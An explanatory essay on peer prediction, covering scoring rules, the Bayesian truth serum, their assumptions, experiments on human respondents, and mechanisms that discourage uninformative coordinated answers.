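# Peer prediction: rewarding honest reports that can never be checked

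## How can an honest report be rewarded when nobody can check it?

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward people, or AI systems, for honest reports that nobody can check against the truth. The designer, who sets the payment rule and collects the reports, scores each report against the reports of others. Two papers founded the field. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the simpler mechanism that gave the field its name, and the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

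Product reviews are the standard example. A buyer who rates a hotel or a camera describes an experience that only she had, and there may be no fact about the product's quality apart from such experiences. Studies by Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback after a transaction and that sellers received negative feedback only 1 percent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers*. Those figures are equally consistent with excellent sellers and with disappointed customers who keep quiet. Faltings adds in a 2023 survey, *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, that when reviewers aren't rewarded, they write mostly to promote a product or to vent anger, so ratings often cluster at both ends of the scale.

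Editors and conference chairs similarly ask for expert opinions that they lack the time or knowledge to form themselves. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received roughly 2,400 submissions a decade ago and more than 21,000 in its latest cycle, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a study of reviewers who trade favourable scores. Only a survey respondent herself knows whether she enjoyed a film or how often she drives after drinking. Even a checkable outcome may arrive too late to base payments on, or may depend on the reports themselves. In the draft of their paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give the example of an admissions committee member with an effective veto, who can always make the outcome agree with her by voting against the candidate.

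In all these cases the designer wants to learn a respondent's signal, which is whatever she privately observed or believes. Before seeing her signal, the respondent has a prior, a set of probabilities for what the truth might be and for what people will observe in each case. A common prior is one that all respondents share. Because a respondent's pay depends on what others report, her best report depends on how they behave. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no respondent can gain by changing only her own. They especially want a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports her own signal.

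### Paying for a forecast

The main tool is older than peer prediction. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays for a probability forecast so that stating one's true probabilities gives the highest expected pay. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain has probability q and announces p. Under the logarithmic rule she receives ln p if it rains and ln(1 − p) if it stays dry, so she expects

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

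The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. Her expected score therefore peaks only at p = q, which makes the rule strictly proper. The scores are never positive, but the designer can add a constant to every payment, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without moving the peak.

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, such as whether it rained, but a restaurant review has no such outcome. Miller and colleagues use another rater's report instead.

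### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest way to use a second report is output agreement, which rewards a respondent for giving the same answer as a peer. It sometimes works, as in the ESP game, which Faltings cites. Strangers earned points for typing the same keyword for an image, and their answers became labels for training early computer-vision systems. A player who sees a dog can expect her partner to type "dog". Output agreement is less reliable when an honest observation is unusual.

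Miller and colleagues show this with a small example. A product is of type H or type L, with probability 0.5 each. A rater who tries it sees either a good signal, h, or a bad one, l. She sees h with probability 0.85 if the type is H and 0.45 if it is L, so the overall probability of h is 0.65. If she sees l, her probability for type H falls by Bayes' rule from 0.5 to 0.15 × 0.5 / 0.35, or about 0.214. She then expects her peer, who tries the same product, to see h with probability 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45, or about 0.54.

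Her bad experience lowers her estimate of the chance that another rater will report h from 0.65 to 0.54, but h is still more likely than l. If the designer pays a dollar for a match, she expects 54 cents from falsely reporting h and 46 cents from honestly reporting l, so she lies. A rater who saw h also reports h, so the designer receives only h reports, whatever the product was like. Faltings gives the example of an airline with an excellent reputation, where a passenger whose flight was eight hours late and whose baggage disappeared does best to report good service.

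### How the mechanism works

Miller and colleagues keep the peer's report and change what the designer compares it with. The rater still reports only h or l. The designer, who knows the prior and the signal probabilities, works out what her report implies about the peer. A report of l becomes a forecast that the peer will report h with probability 0.54, and a report of h becomes a forecast of 0.71 (the 2004 draft misprints this figure once as 0.51). The designer then looks up what the peer actually reported and scores the forecast by the logarithmic rule. Four payments are possible:

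| | Peer reports h | Peer reports l |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports h | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Rater reports l | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A rater who saw l believes that 0.54 is the right forecast. Reporting l enters that forecast for her and earns −0.69 in expectation. Falsely reporting h enters 0.71 and earns −0.75 (−0.76 without rounding the intermediate probabilities). The lie earns 0.28 more than the truth if the peer reports h, which is more likely, but 0.48 less if the peer reports l, which happens often enough to outweigh the gains. A rater who saw h also does better by telling the truth, earning −0.60 in expectation rather than −0.67.

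An honest rater who has a bad experience will often earn less than if they had lied. Miller and colleagues worried that raters would blame these losses on their honesty rather than on chance. They suggested that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system, since few raters can verify the mathematics themselves.

The general proof starts from the assumption that everyone else reports truthfully. The peer's report is then the peer's signal, and the rater forms a belief about it from her own signal and the common prior. The designer converts each report she could make into a forecast of the peer's report. If she reports honestly, the forecast matches her belief, and under a strictly proper rule any other forecast earns her less in expectation. She therefore strictly prefers honesty, and since the same is true of every other rater, truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium. She does not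 have to calculate any probabilities herself, as long as she trusts the designer to do it correctly. The proof does not rule out other equilibria, including uninformative ones in which reports do not depend on the signals the designer wants.

The step from "every other forecast" to "every other report" requires that different signals imply different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If two signals led to the same forecast, both reports would earn the same and the rater would have no reason to prefer the true one. For example, if the weather has no bearing on how the next diner will rate the food, no score based on that rating can give a diner a reason to report the weather honestly. Miller and colleagues prove that when product types generate different signals, two signals lead to exactly the same forecast only by coincidence.

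A careless design can still violate the condition. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in economic theory, describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades whose score used a quantity constructed to be independent of the grader's own signal, so a grader who gave everything the same grade did at least as well as an honest one. For a related reason, Faltings says that most of these mechanisms don't work for personal data such as health or income, because one person's income is not a second observation of another's. Several correlated measurements from the same person can sometimes be used instead.

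### Paying for effort

An honest rating is of little use if the rater never looked at the product. Staff at Slashdot, a technology news site whose users earned points for moderating comments, noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. Conferences have a newer version of this problem when reviewers use AI tools without authorisation. *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on peer review in machine learning, mentions that submissions to the 2026 ICML conference contained prompt watermarks meant to restrict such use.

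Miller and colleagues encourage effort by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which preserves the incentive to be honest and increases the reward for knowing something. In the running example, a rater who skips the product does best to report h, with an expected score of −0.656. One who tries it and reports truthfully expects −0.632. The gap is only 0.024 because trying the product changes her report only when she sees l, and even then the honest report improves her score by 0.07. If the effort of trying and rating the product is worth c dollars to her, the multiplier must exceed about 41 times c, so ten cents' worth of effort requires paying more than four dollars per point. A designer who also promises that no payment will be negative pays an honest rater about $2.50 on average for that effort.

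The same multiplier can outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer's friendship with the restaurant's owner, if the designer can put an upper bound on what the reviewer would gain by lying. But where raters can choose how hard to work, that multiplier also affects their effort, so a value high enough to outweigh the friendship may make them work harder than the designer wanted.

Much of this expense is avoidable. In *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, Jurca and Faltings (2006) replaced the scoring rule with a computer search for the lowest payments that still made honesty optimal. In their example, a customer rates a plumber and can gain up to 6 percent of the job's price by lying. The logarithmic rule cost the designer 22 percent of the price per report, the quadratic and spherical rules (two other proper scoring rules) cost 19 and 17 percent, and the cheapest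 scheme cost 7 percent. Across 2,000 randomly generated settings, scoring rules again cost two to three times the minimum.

In *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) designed a precursor of the mechanism for online buyers, with another way to protect the budget. The designer pays each buyer according to how well her report predicts a later buyer's report, and charges the payment to a third participant. The charge doesn't affect anyone's incentives, because no one can influence the payment she funds. However, equally well-informed raters only break even on average, before counting their effort. The later paper therefore discusses collecting deposits in advance or excluding raters who refuse to pay what they owe.

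### A prior that everyone shares

The mechanism computes every forecast from the designer's prior, and the proof assumes that the rater shares that prior. Suppose a rater thought type H was 80 percent likely before she tried the product, while the designer uses 50 percent. After seeing l, she expects her peer to report h with probability 0.66. The mechanism will forecast that probability as 0.54 if she reports l and 0.71 if she reports h. She expects a higher score from the second forecast, so she reports h even though she saw l. In this example, any rater who thinks her peer will report h with probability above about 0.63 does better to report h, whatever she saw.

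Miller and colleagues reply that a site with a long record can estimate the prior. It might sort products into nine types, from those that 10 percent of users rate h to those that 90 percent do, and count how many past products fell into each. Where tastes differ, as between fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies, it can use raters' histories to estimate separate probabilities for each kind of rater. Witkowski and Parkes argue in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012) that this is circular. If past raters were honest without the mechanism, the site didn't need it, and if they were dishonest, the site can't estimate the correct prior from their ratings. The objection is strongest for a site starting with no record. A designer who could pay for a sample of trusted evaluations would avoid it.

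For raters whose beliefs differ from the designer's, Miller and colleagues suggest asking them to state their priors as well, preferably before they try the product. Even a small difference in beliefs can make lying more profitable than honesty. *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) considers a buyer who can gain 5 percent of a product's price by falsely reporting high quality, under payments that the designer has cut to the minimum budget. The designer believes that the product is good with probability 0.80. If the buyer puts it at 0.82, lying after a bad experience earns 0.087 of the price, while telling the truth earns 0.082.

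Letting the buyer declare her prior afterwards makes matters worse. She can claim that she had thought the product good with probability only 0.11, then report high quality. The final belief this implies is nearly the same as her true one, but she earns 0.176, about twice what honesty would earn her. Different pairs of prior and signal can lead to the same final belief, and she can choose the pair that pays best. Collecting priors before the purchase prevents this, but it requires an intermediary between buyer and seller, delays the purchase and makes people supply probability distributions, which is tedious. Jurca and Faltings prefer payments that keep honesty optimal for every prior within a chosen range around the designer's prior.

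Despite these replies, nobody had applied the original mechanism in practice by 2023, according to Faltings, because the designer must know the raters' beliefs and those beliefs must be identical. Prelec's mechanism doesn't require the designer to know the respondents' beliefs, but the respondents must still share a prior.

### Raters who dislike risk

The proof also assumes that raters care only about their average pay. In the running example, a rater who saw l has no reason to lie even if she dislikes risk, because her honest report is also the safer one. A rater who saw h gets a better average by reporting honestly, but she risks a score of −1.24, whereas a false report of l never scores below −0.77. If she dislikes risk enough, she will report l.

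Miller and colleagues offer three remedies for raters' aversion to risk. A designer who knows how a rater values money can adjust the payments to cancel that aversion. A designer who does not know this can pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives the rater a better chance of a fixed prize. In experiments, this has worked imperfectly, and best when raters understood the procedure well. The designer can also score each rater against many peers and pay the average. Averaging removes the luck of drawing an odd peer, but not the risk from not knowing the product's type, which affects all the peers at once.

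Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. For each possible score, honesty must give at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy does. Anyone who prefers a higher score will then be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. The researchers found that no existing mechanism naturally met this standard without strong assumptions, and built one that does when there are only two possible signals.

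### Knowing what the peer will say

The hardest assumption to defend is that a rater knows nothing about her peer's report beyond what her own signal implies. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied the same weakness inside firms. A boss who cannot verify an employee's work may have to reward her for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate. This motivates her to study the problem, but also to work out what the boss thinks. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up such incentive pay to keep its employees honest.

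In peer prediction, the peer takes the place of the boss in Prendergast's model. If the rater who saw l has also overheard other customers praising the product, she might expect h from her peer with probability 0.7. That is above the switching point of 0.63, so she reports h. The designer pays her for forecasting well, and she does, but her report leaves out her own bad experience. Miller and colleagues concede that in Prendergast's model no scoring rule can separate what the rater saw from what she knows about her judge.

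One solution is to ask raters for the other things they know that help predict a peer's ratings. An economist on an interdisciplinary grant panel, who has some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal, can rate it separately from each discipline's point of view. Restaurant reviewers can rate food, decor and service, and the incentive for honesty returns once no remaining detail, such as how crowded the room was, helps predict another diner's ratings. It also helps to hide which peer will do the scoring, since a rater who does not know whom she must predict may be unable to tell which way to shade her report. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that a boss who wants independent estimates should conceal his own until the last moment and, teamwork aside, keep employees from comparing theirs, though it says real bosses usually do the opposite.

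A full account of a meal or a manuscript could run to pages, but the designer usually wants only a few stars. Miller and colleagues showed that raters will compress what they know honestly in a special case, with two product types and signals that run from worse to better evidence, but left richer settings open. In their method, the designer divides the scale of beliefs about the product into equal intervals, treats each report as the midpoint of its interval and applies the quadratic rule, under which a forecast closer to the rater's true belief always earns more in expectation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, still say that existing methods fail to reward honest compression. Their solution, which covers rankings, pays a reviewer according to how many pairs of items she and a randomly drawn peer put in the same order. They prove that honesty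 is then the best policy under a broad class of models of how people's rankings vary.

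## Can it work when the designer does not know what people expect?

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks people what they expect. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question, then estimates what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. The designer doesn't have to supply a prior, because the estimates show what people expected.

### The two scores

A respondent's pay has two parts. The first, her information score, depends on the answer she gave:

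ln (actual frequency of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted frequencies).

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The score is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents collectively predicted. A popular answer scores zero if it is only as common as they predicted.

The second part, the prediction score, rewards accurate estimates. For each possible answer k, the designer takes the actual frequency xₖ and the respondent's estimate yₖ, computes xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ), and adds up the results. The total is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to frequencies, so the respondent does best by stating the frequencies she expects. If the two parts have equal weight, the respondents' scores sum to zero, so a designer who wants people to gain on average must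 also pay them for taking part.

### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have will tend to give a higher estimate of how common this is than people who haven't. Suppose a woman who exaggerated hers thinks 60 percent of people have done the same, and expects more scrupulous respondents to guess 40 percent. She should then expect the average guess to fall between 40 and 60 percent. Since her own best estimate of the truth is 60 percent, she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. A scrupulous respondent expects the same of "no" for the same reason, and neither has to believe that she is in the majority.

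The argument depends on people treating their own answer as evidence about other people's answers, which psychologists have observed many times. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" effect and considered it egocentric, but Dawes later argued that it is reasonable to learn from your own answer as a sample of one.

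The product example from Miller and colleagues shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a very large number of raters try the product and all report honestly. Those who saw h predict that 71 percent of reports will be h, and those who saw l predict 54 percent. If the product is of type H, 85 percent of raters see h, so the geometric mean of the predictions for h is 0.712 to the power 0.85, times 0.536 to the power 0.15, or about 0.682. The actual frequency is 0.85, and a report of h therefore scores ln(0.85 / 0.682), or 0.220. The other scores follow in the same way:

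| | Product is type H | Product is type L |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency of h | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for h | 0.6819 | 0.6087 |
| Information score for reporting h | +0.220 | −0.302 |
| Actual frequency of l | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for l | 0.3098 | 0.3748 |
| Information score for reporting l | −0.725 | +0.384 |

A rater who saw l gives type H a probability of 0.214. If she reports l, she expects 0.214 × (−0.725) + 0.786 × 0.384, or about +0.15. If she reports h, she expects 0.214 × 0.220 + 0.786 × (−0.302), or about −0.19. A rater who saw h gives type H a probability of 0.654, so she expects about +0.04 from reporting honestly and about −0.34 from lying.

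The rater who saw l still thinks that h will be the more common report, which is why she lied under output agreement. Here that belief gives her no reason to lie, because she thinks other raters have overestimated how common h will be. Her prediction score doesn't depend on which answer she gives. It averages about −0.06 for a rater who saw l and −0.09 for one who saw h. An honest rater who saw h therefore expects to lose about 0.05 in total, which is one reason for the fee.

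### What the proof needs

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest predictions form a strict equilibrium under several conditions. As in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, a respondent must expect her peers to be honest, and different signals must lead to different expectations about others. Respondents must also share a prior and learn from their signals in the same way, so two people with the same answer should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that predictions in fact vary considerably among people who give the same answer, and doubt that people have any "prior" belief untouched by their own preferences. A designer could test the assumption on the survey's own data, but Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025) found no study that reported doing so.

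The sample must also be so large that no single respondent noticeably changes the frequencies. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) shows how the method can fail with three people. Prelec's formula for finite groups compares each respondent with one other at a time and leaves both out of the count, so only one answer remains. The formula also adds a small correction to avoid frequencies of zero, which makes the "actual frequency" of h two thirds if the remaining answer is h and one third if it is l. In the paper's example, raters who saw h predict h with probability 0.764, and those who saw l predict h with probability 0.339. Both frequencies are lower than the corresponding predictions, so h can never be surprisingly common. A rater who saw h expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting honestly and +0.30 for lying.

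Their robust version asks the same two questions but works with three or more people. To score one rater's answer, the designer takes a second rater's prediction and moves it up if the first reported h, or down if she reported l. The prediction moves by its distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The designer then treats the adjusted number as a forecast of a third rater's report and scores it by the quadratic rule, which gives a higher expected score to forecasts closer to the first rater's true belief.

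In the product example, suppose the first rater saw l and the second saw h, so the second predicts 0.71. Someone who knew both signals would expect h from the third rater with probability 0.59. If the first rater honestly reports l, the forecast falls to 0.42. If she falsely reports h, it rises to 1, which is further from 0.59. Now suppose the second rater also saw l, so she predicts 0.54. Someone who knew both signals would expect h with probability 0.48. An honest report lowers the forecast to 0.07 and a false one raises it to 1, so the honest report is again closer, but only slightly. The first rater doesn't know which case she is in, but an honest report is better for her in both.

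Payments in this version are never negative. It still assumes a common prior and handles only questions with two possible answers, although Radanovic and Faltings published a version for questions with more answers in 2013.

### Picking the right answer from a crowd

Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions for another purpose in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that is more common than the crowd predicted and treats it as correct. The rule can help when most people are wrong. In *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (2019), Prelec illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 67 percent of respondents said yes. They were as confident as those who said no, so giving more weight to confident answers would not have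 helped.

The predictions were more informative, because people who knew the right answer also knew that many others would get it wrong, whereas people who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected most others to agree with them. Respondents as a group expected 77 percent to say yes and 23 percent to say no. "No" received 33 percent, ten points more than predicted, so the rule selects it. The rule can also select the majority answer. When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64 percent correctly said yes, against a prediction of 59 percent, so the rule selects "yes".

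This rule only combines the answers people give, so it does not by itself make anyone honest. It also requires a question with one right answer, whereas the truth serum can be used for questions like the one about tax deductions, where "yes" is true for some people and "no" for others. On a factual question, the truth serum can give a low score to someone who honestly believed the answer was Philadelphia. Weaver and Prelec compare her to a student who gets an exam question wrong: she had good reason to give the answer she believed, even though she lost marks for it.

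Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that their rule chose the correct answer more often than majority voting or weighting votes by confidence. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original findings in 2022, but that in their own study the rule was not significantly better than either alternative. Three other studies found little advantage over simpler methods, though their respondents had hardly any relevant knowledge.

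### Tests on people

The truth serum's best-known use was in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked about ten practices, such as reporting only the studies that "worked". They told some respondents, chosen at random, that they would give money to charity on the respondents' behalf according to a formula that rewarded truthful answers. The instructions linked to Prelec's original paper but said that respondents did not need to understand the formula. These respondents admitted to more of the practices, especially the ones they considered hard to defend. John and colleagues estimated that the true prevalence of some practices approached 100 percent.

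More admissions probably mean more honesty, since few scientists would invent misconduct of their own, but nobody could check. Lehmann also sees a contradiction in the design. The truth serum makes honesty the best strategy only if everyone else is honest, but the survey asked respondents to estimate how many of the guilty would admit their misconduct, so the researchers expected some of them to lie.

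Weaver and Prelec found a way to catch false answers. They gave people lists of names, brands and technical terms, a third of which they had made up, and asked which ones they recognised. In two experiments they also offered some respondents a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for each item claimed, to tempt them to exaggerate. These are the shares of made-up items that respondents claimed to recognise:

| | No truth serum | No truth serum, bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum, bonus for claims |
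|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Claims about genuine items hardly fell. Without the bonus, they went from 58 to 57 percent in the first experiment and from 58 to 54 percent in the second. Respondents had therefore become more accurate, and were not just saying no to everything. They still fell for a few invented items. More than half of the truth-serum group in the second experiment claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they confused it with "interjection".

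In another experiment, with 70 people, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, again paying both groups for each item claimed. The oath group claimed 52 percent of the made-up items and the truth-serum group 21 percent. In a final experiment, 114 people voted on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public arts fund. When the vote was binding, 44 percent were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76 percent were in favour without the truth serum and 47 percent with it. The truth serum had a weaker effect in a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee in 2010. Lehmann reports that support was 40 percent in real votes, 81 percent in hypothetical votes and 66 percent in hypothetical votes with the truth serum.

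The largest test is by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 percent tails. The control group reported 43 percent, and the truth-serum group, which heard about a truth-detecting algorithm, reported 47 percent. A dice experiment with about 3,000 people had similar results. The truth-serum groups could also win a bonus, but raising the control group's pay to match did not make its members more honest.

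Coin flips are an odd test of this mechanism, however, because one person's flip is not evidence about anyone else's. If everyone is honest and expects half the reports to be heads, heads and tails both score zero, so the truth serum gives workers no reason to forgo the extra cent. The theory therefore can't explain why they became more honest.

### The scoring or the promise?

A simpler explanation is that respondents believed the researchers. In most of these experiments, researchers told respondents that truthful answers would earn more, but not how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an old psychology technique of attaching people to a fake lie detector. If people believe the claim, the researcher doesn't need a working mechanism. The claim may also be false, since the conditions of Prelec's proof may not hold.

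The dice experiment by Frank and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of being told that an algorithm is scoring the answers. One group saw the current score for each answer, and another was told only that an algorithm was in use. Both groups reported more honestly than the control group. Seeing the scores did not significantly improve reports of single rolls any further, although it did make the totals over five rolls look somewhat more honest. The researchers concede that, where people saw no scores, the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may explain the whole improvement, and that the threat of an angry god might have worked as well.

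Weaver and Prelec also tried removing the promise. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents, then showed them the payments after each item. As the survey went on, these people claimed fewer made-up items. By the last quarter they were claiming fewer than the control group from the second experiment, and no more than its truth-serum group. This is the best evidence that people respond to the scores themselves. But the sample was tiny, and the comparison groups came from another experiment. The researchers also used fixed scores from that experiment and didn't ask for predictions, so respondents were learning from a fixed list of payments that punished false claims rather than playing the game that Prelec analysed.

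The way researchers pay people can also undermine the theory. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment and all of Frank and colleagues' experiments, only the top third of scorers won a bonus. Someone trying to reach the top third may prefer a risky answer to the one with the best average score. Lehmann considers this a serious distortion in principle but doubts that it mattered much in practice, because few participants understood the scoring.

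Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, including the truth serum and many of its successors, and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful to be "limited and generally weak". The intimidation method had a small but consistent effect, but most of the mechanisms had hardly been tested on people. Lehmann blames their complexity, since a payment rule that nobody can explain to respondents can't influence them. *Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) likewise objects that asking for predictions makes a survey more demanding and less transparent. Weaver and Prelec had suggested partly remedying this by collecting predictions from a small random sample and asking everyone else only for their answers.

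Lehmann thinks peer prediction should be judged against asking people without any incentive, which often works well and did better than peer prediction in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Lehmann therefore doesn't yet recommend these mechanisms for science, policy or business, and would like to see simpler ones. One candidate is peer betting, in which respondents bet on how others will answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested this, explaining the payments in full and never hinting that honesty was best. Their participants had to guess which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from it as a clue. Those who bet on their peers did more of this work than those who received flat pay, but less than those who bet on the right answer.

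## What stops everyone from giving the same empty answer?

In the mechanism of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, a rater does best by reporting honestly only if she expects the other raters to be honest. If they all report h, whatever they see, each earns −0.34. A rater who alone switched to l would earn −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. When everyone is honest, raters average −0.63. They would therefore all do better by agreeing to always report h, which gives the designer no information and saves them the trouble of trying the product. Always reporting l is also an equilibrium, though raters earn less from it than from honesty.

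The designer can't stop the same empty answer from being profitable by adjusting the four payments. To make honesty worthwhile, she must pay more for h than for l when the peer reports h, and more for l than for h when the peer reports l. That makes both constant answers equilibria. An honest rater matches the peer only some of the time, and a mismatch always pays less than a match would have. The rater's average payment is therefore below the larger of the two matching payments, which everyone could collect every time by always giving that answer. Jurca and Faltings proved that this holds for any such rule with two possible answers and one peer.

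Adding more peers or more possible answers does not remove every uninformative equilibrium. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) considered the same payment rule in a game where players have no private information and each picks a report. If the number of possible reports is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, perhaps one in which players choose at random. The same strategies, which reveal nothing to the designer, remain an equilibrium when players have private signals. If everyone else ignores their signals, a player's own signal does not help predict their reports, so the player gains nothing by using it.

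Giving the same empty answer need not pay well, however. Prelec proved that, with an infinitely large sample, no equilibrium under his truth serum pays respondents more in total than honesty. Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups lacks this property, and raters who all give the same answer can earn the maximum. Miller and colleagues had hoped raters would settle on honesty anyway, because they can't easily confer and many would rather tell the truth.

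### The candy experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested that hope on 1,988 online workers in 861 games. The players took the role of children collecting sweets on Halloween from a house of unknown type. One type gave out M&M's 20 percent of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gave out M&M's 70 percent of the time. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown it was one kind or the other. In four of the five treatments, the clown paid each player according to what the others claimed. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk but could see a summary of earlier claims.

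The first two payment rules compared each player with one other player. The next two used an idea from Jurca and Faltings, who had shown that with at least four raters, the designer can make unanimous answers unstable or unprofitable. To do this, the designer pays a rater the most for agreeing with a majority of the others but not all of them.

| Payment rule | Games ending in empty agreement | Games ending in honesty |
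|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | About 46%, all claiming M&M's | 5% |
| Matching on either pays $1.50 | 36%, all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimous players gain by switching | Under 5%, split three to one | None |
| Unanimity pays $0.15, honesty about $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

In the first treatment, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start. Players would have earned an average of $0.91 by reporting honestly, compared with $1.50 if they all claimed M&M's. When the two matching payments were made equal, players settled on gummy bears instead, which were slightly more common. Some players explained afterwards that they had noticed this difference and used it to coordinate.

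The four-player rules prevented empty agreement, but no group became honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded. In the fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat $0.90, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. About 15 percent did so under the first rule, 20 percent under the third and 16 percent under the fourth.

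That comparison is imperfect, since the people on flat pay also never saw anyone else's claims. The researchers deliberately presented a false claim as an acceptable move, and keeping the same groups together for many rounds made coordination easier. Their main caveat is that honesty took no extra effort in this game, because the player already had the sweet in her hand and reporting it was less work than devising a strategy. They suggest that peer prediction may do better where finding out the truth takes effort. Another experiment, by Faltings and others in 2014, found no problem with empty agreement, but its questions had many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on one.

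*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) reports a box-guessing experiment in which making an informed guess took effort. The 210 participants could get a clue by counting the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with flat pay, betting on other people's guesses made participants about 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting, and paying them for correct guesses made them 23 points more likely. The betting estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 27 points), but it suggests that peer-based pay can motivate work that flat pay doesn't.

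The researchers also tried the bets in a survey of British residents during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants who placed bets admitted to more breaches of the safety guidance than those who received flat pay, though nobody could check their answers.

These bets pay the share of people who give an answer minus the expected share, which the designer announces in advance. If everybody gives the same answer, the designer cancels the bets. An answer therefore earns nothing just for being popular, but the designer must know what share to expect. A multi-task mechanism gets this information from the raters' other answers.

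### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed the first such mechanism for questions with two answers. Suppose two raters both try product A, while the first also tries B and the second also tries C. The designer pays each of them a dollar if their reports on A agree, then takes a dollar from each if the first rater's report on B matches the second's report on C. Reports on different products agree only by coincidence, so the rate at which they agree measures how often these two raters would agree without looking at the products. The raters mustn't know which products will be used for the reward and which for the deduction.

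If both raters always say h, they win a dollar on A and lose it on B and C, so they earn nothing. Choosing at random also earns nothing on average. With the probabilities from the running example, two honest raters agree 62.5 percent of the time about the same product and 54.5 percent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²) about different products. Honest reporting therefore earns an average of 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 dollars.

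The subtraction also helps the rater whose experience was unusual. After seeing l, she still thinks her peer is more likely to report h, with probability 0.54. But h matches an unrelated report with probability 0.65, so saying h lowers her score by 0.11 on average. Saying l raises it by 0.11 on average, because l matches her peer with probability 0.46 and an unrelated report with probability 0.35.

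Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The designer needs only a few reports on each task and doesn't have to know the prior. But she must scale up the payments until 0.08 is worth more than the effort of trying a product.

One other arrangement earns both raters the same 0.08. If they both report h for every l and l for every h, they agree exactly as often as before. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proved that a designer who doesn't know the prior can't reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling, because the relabelled reports look the same as honest reports would if the two signals were swapped. This matters little in practice, because a rater who inverts her answers alone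 loses 0.08, and a group that inverts them together gains nothing over honest reporting.

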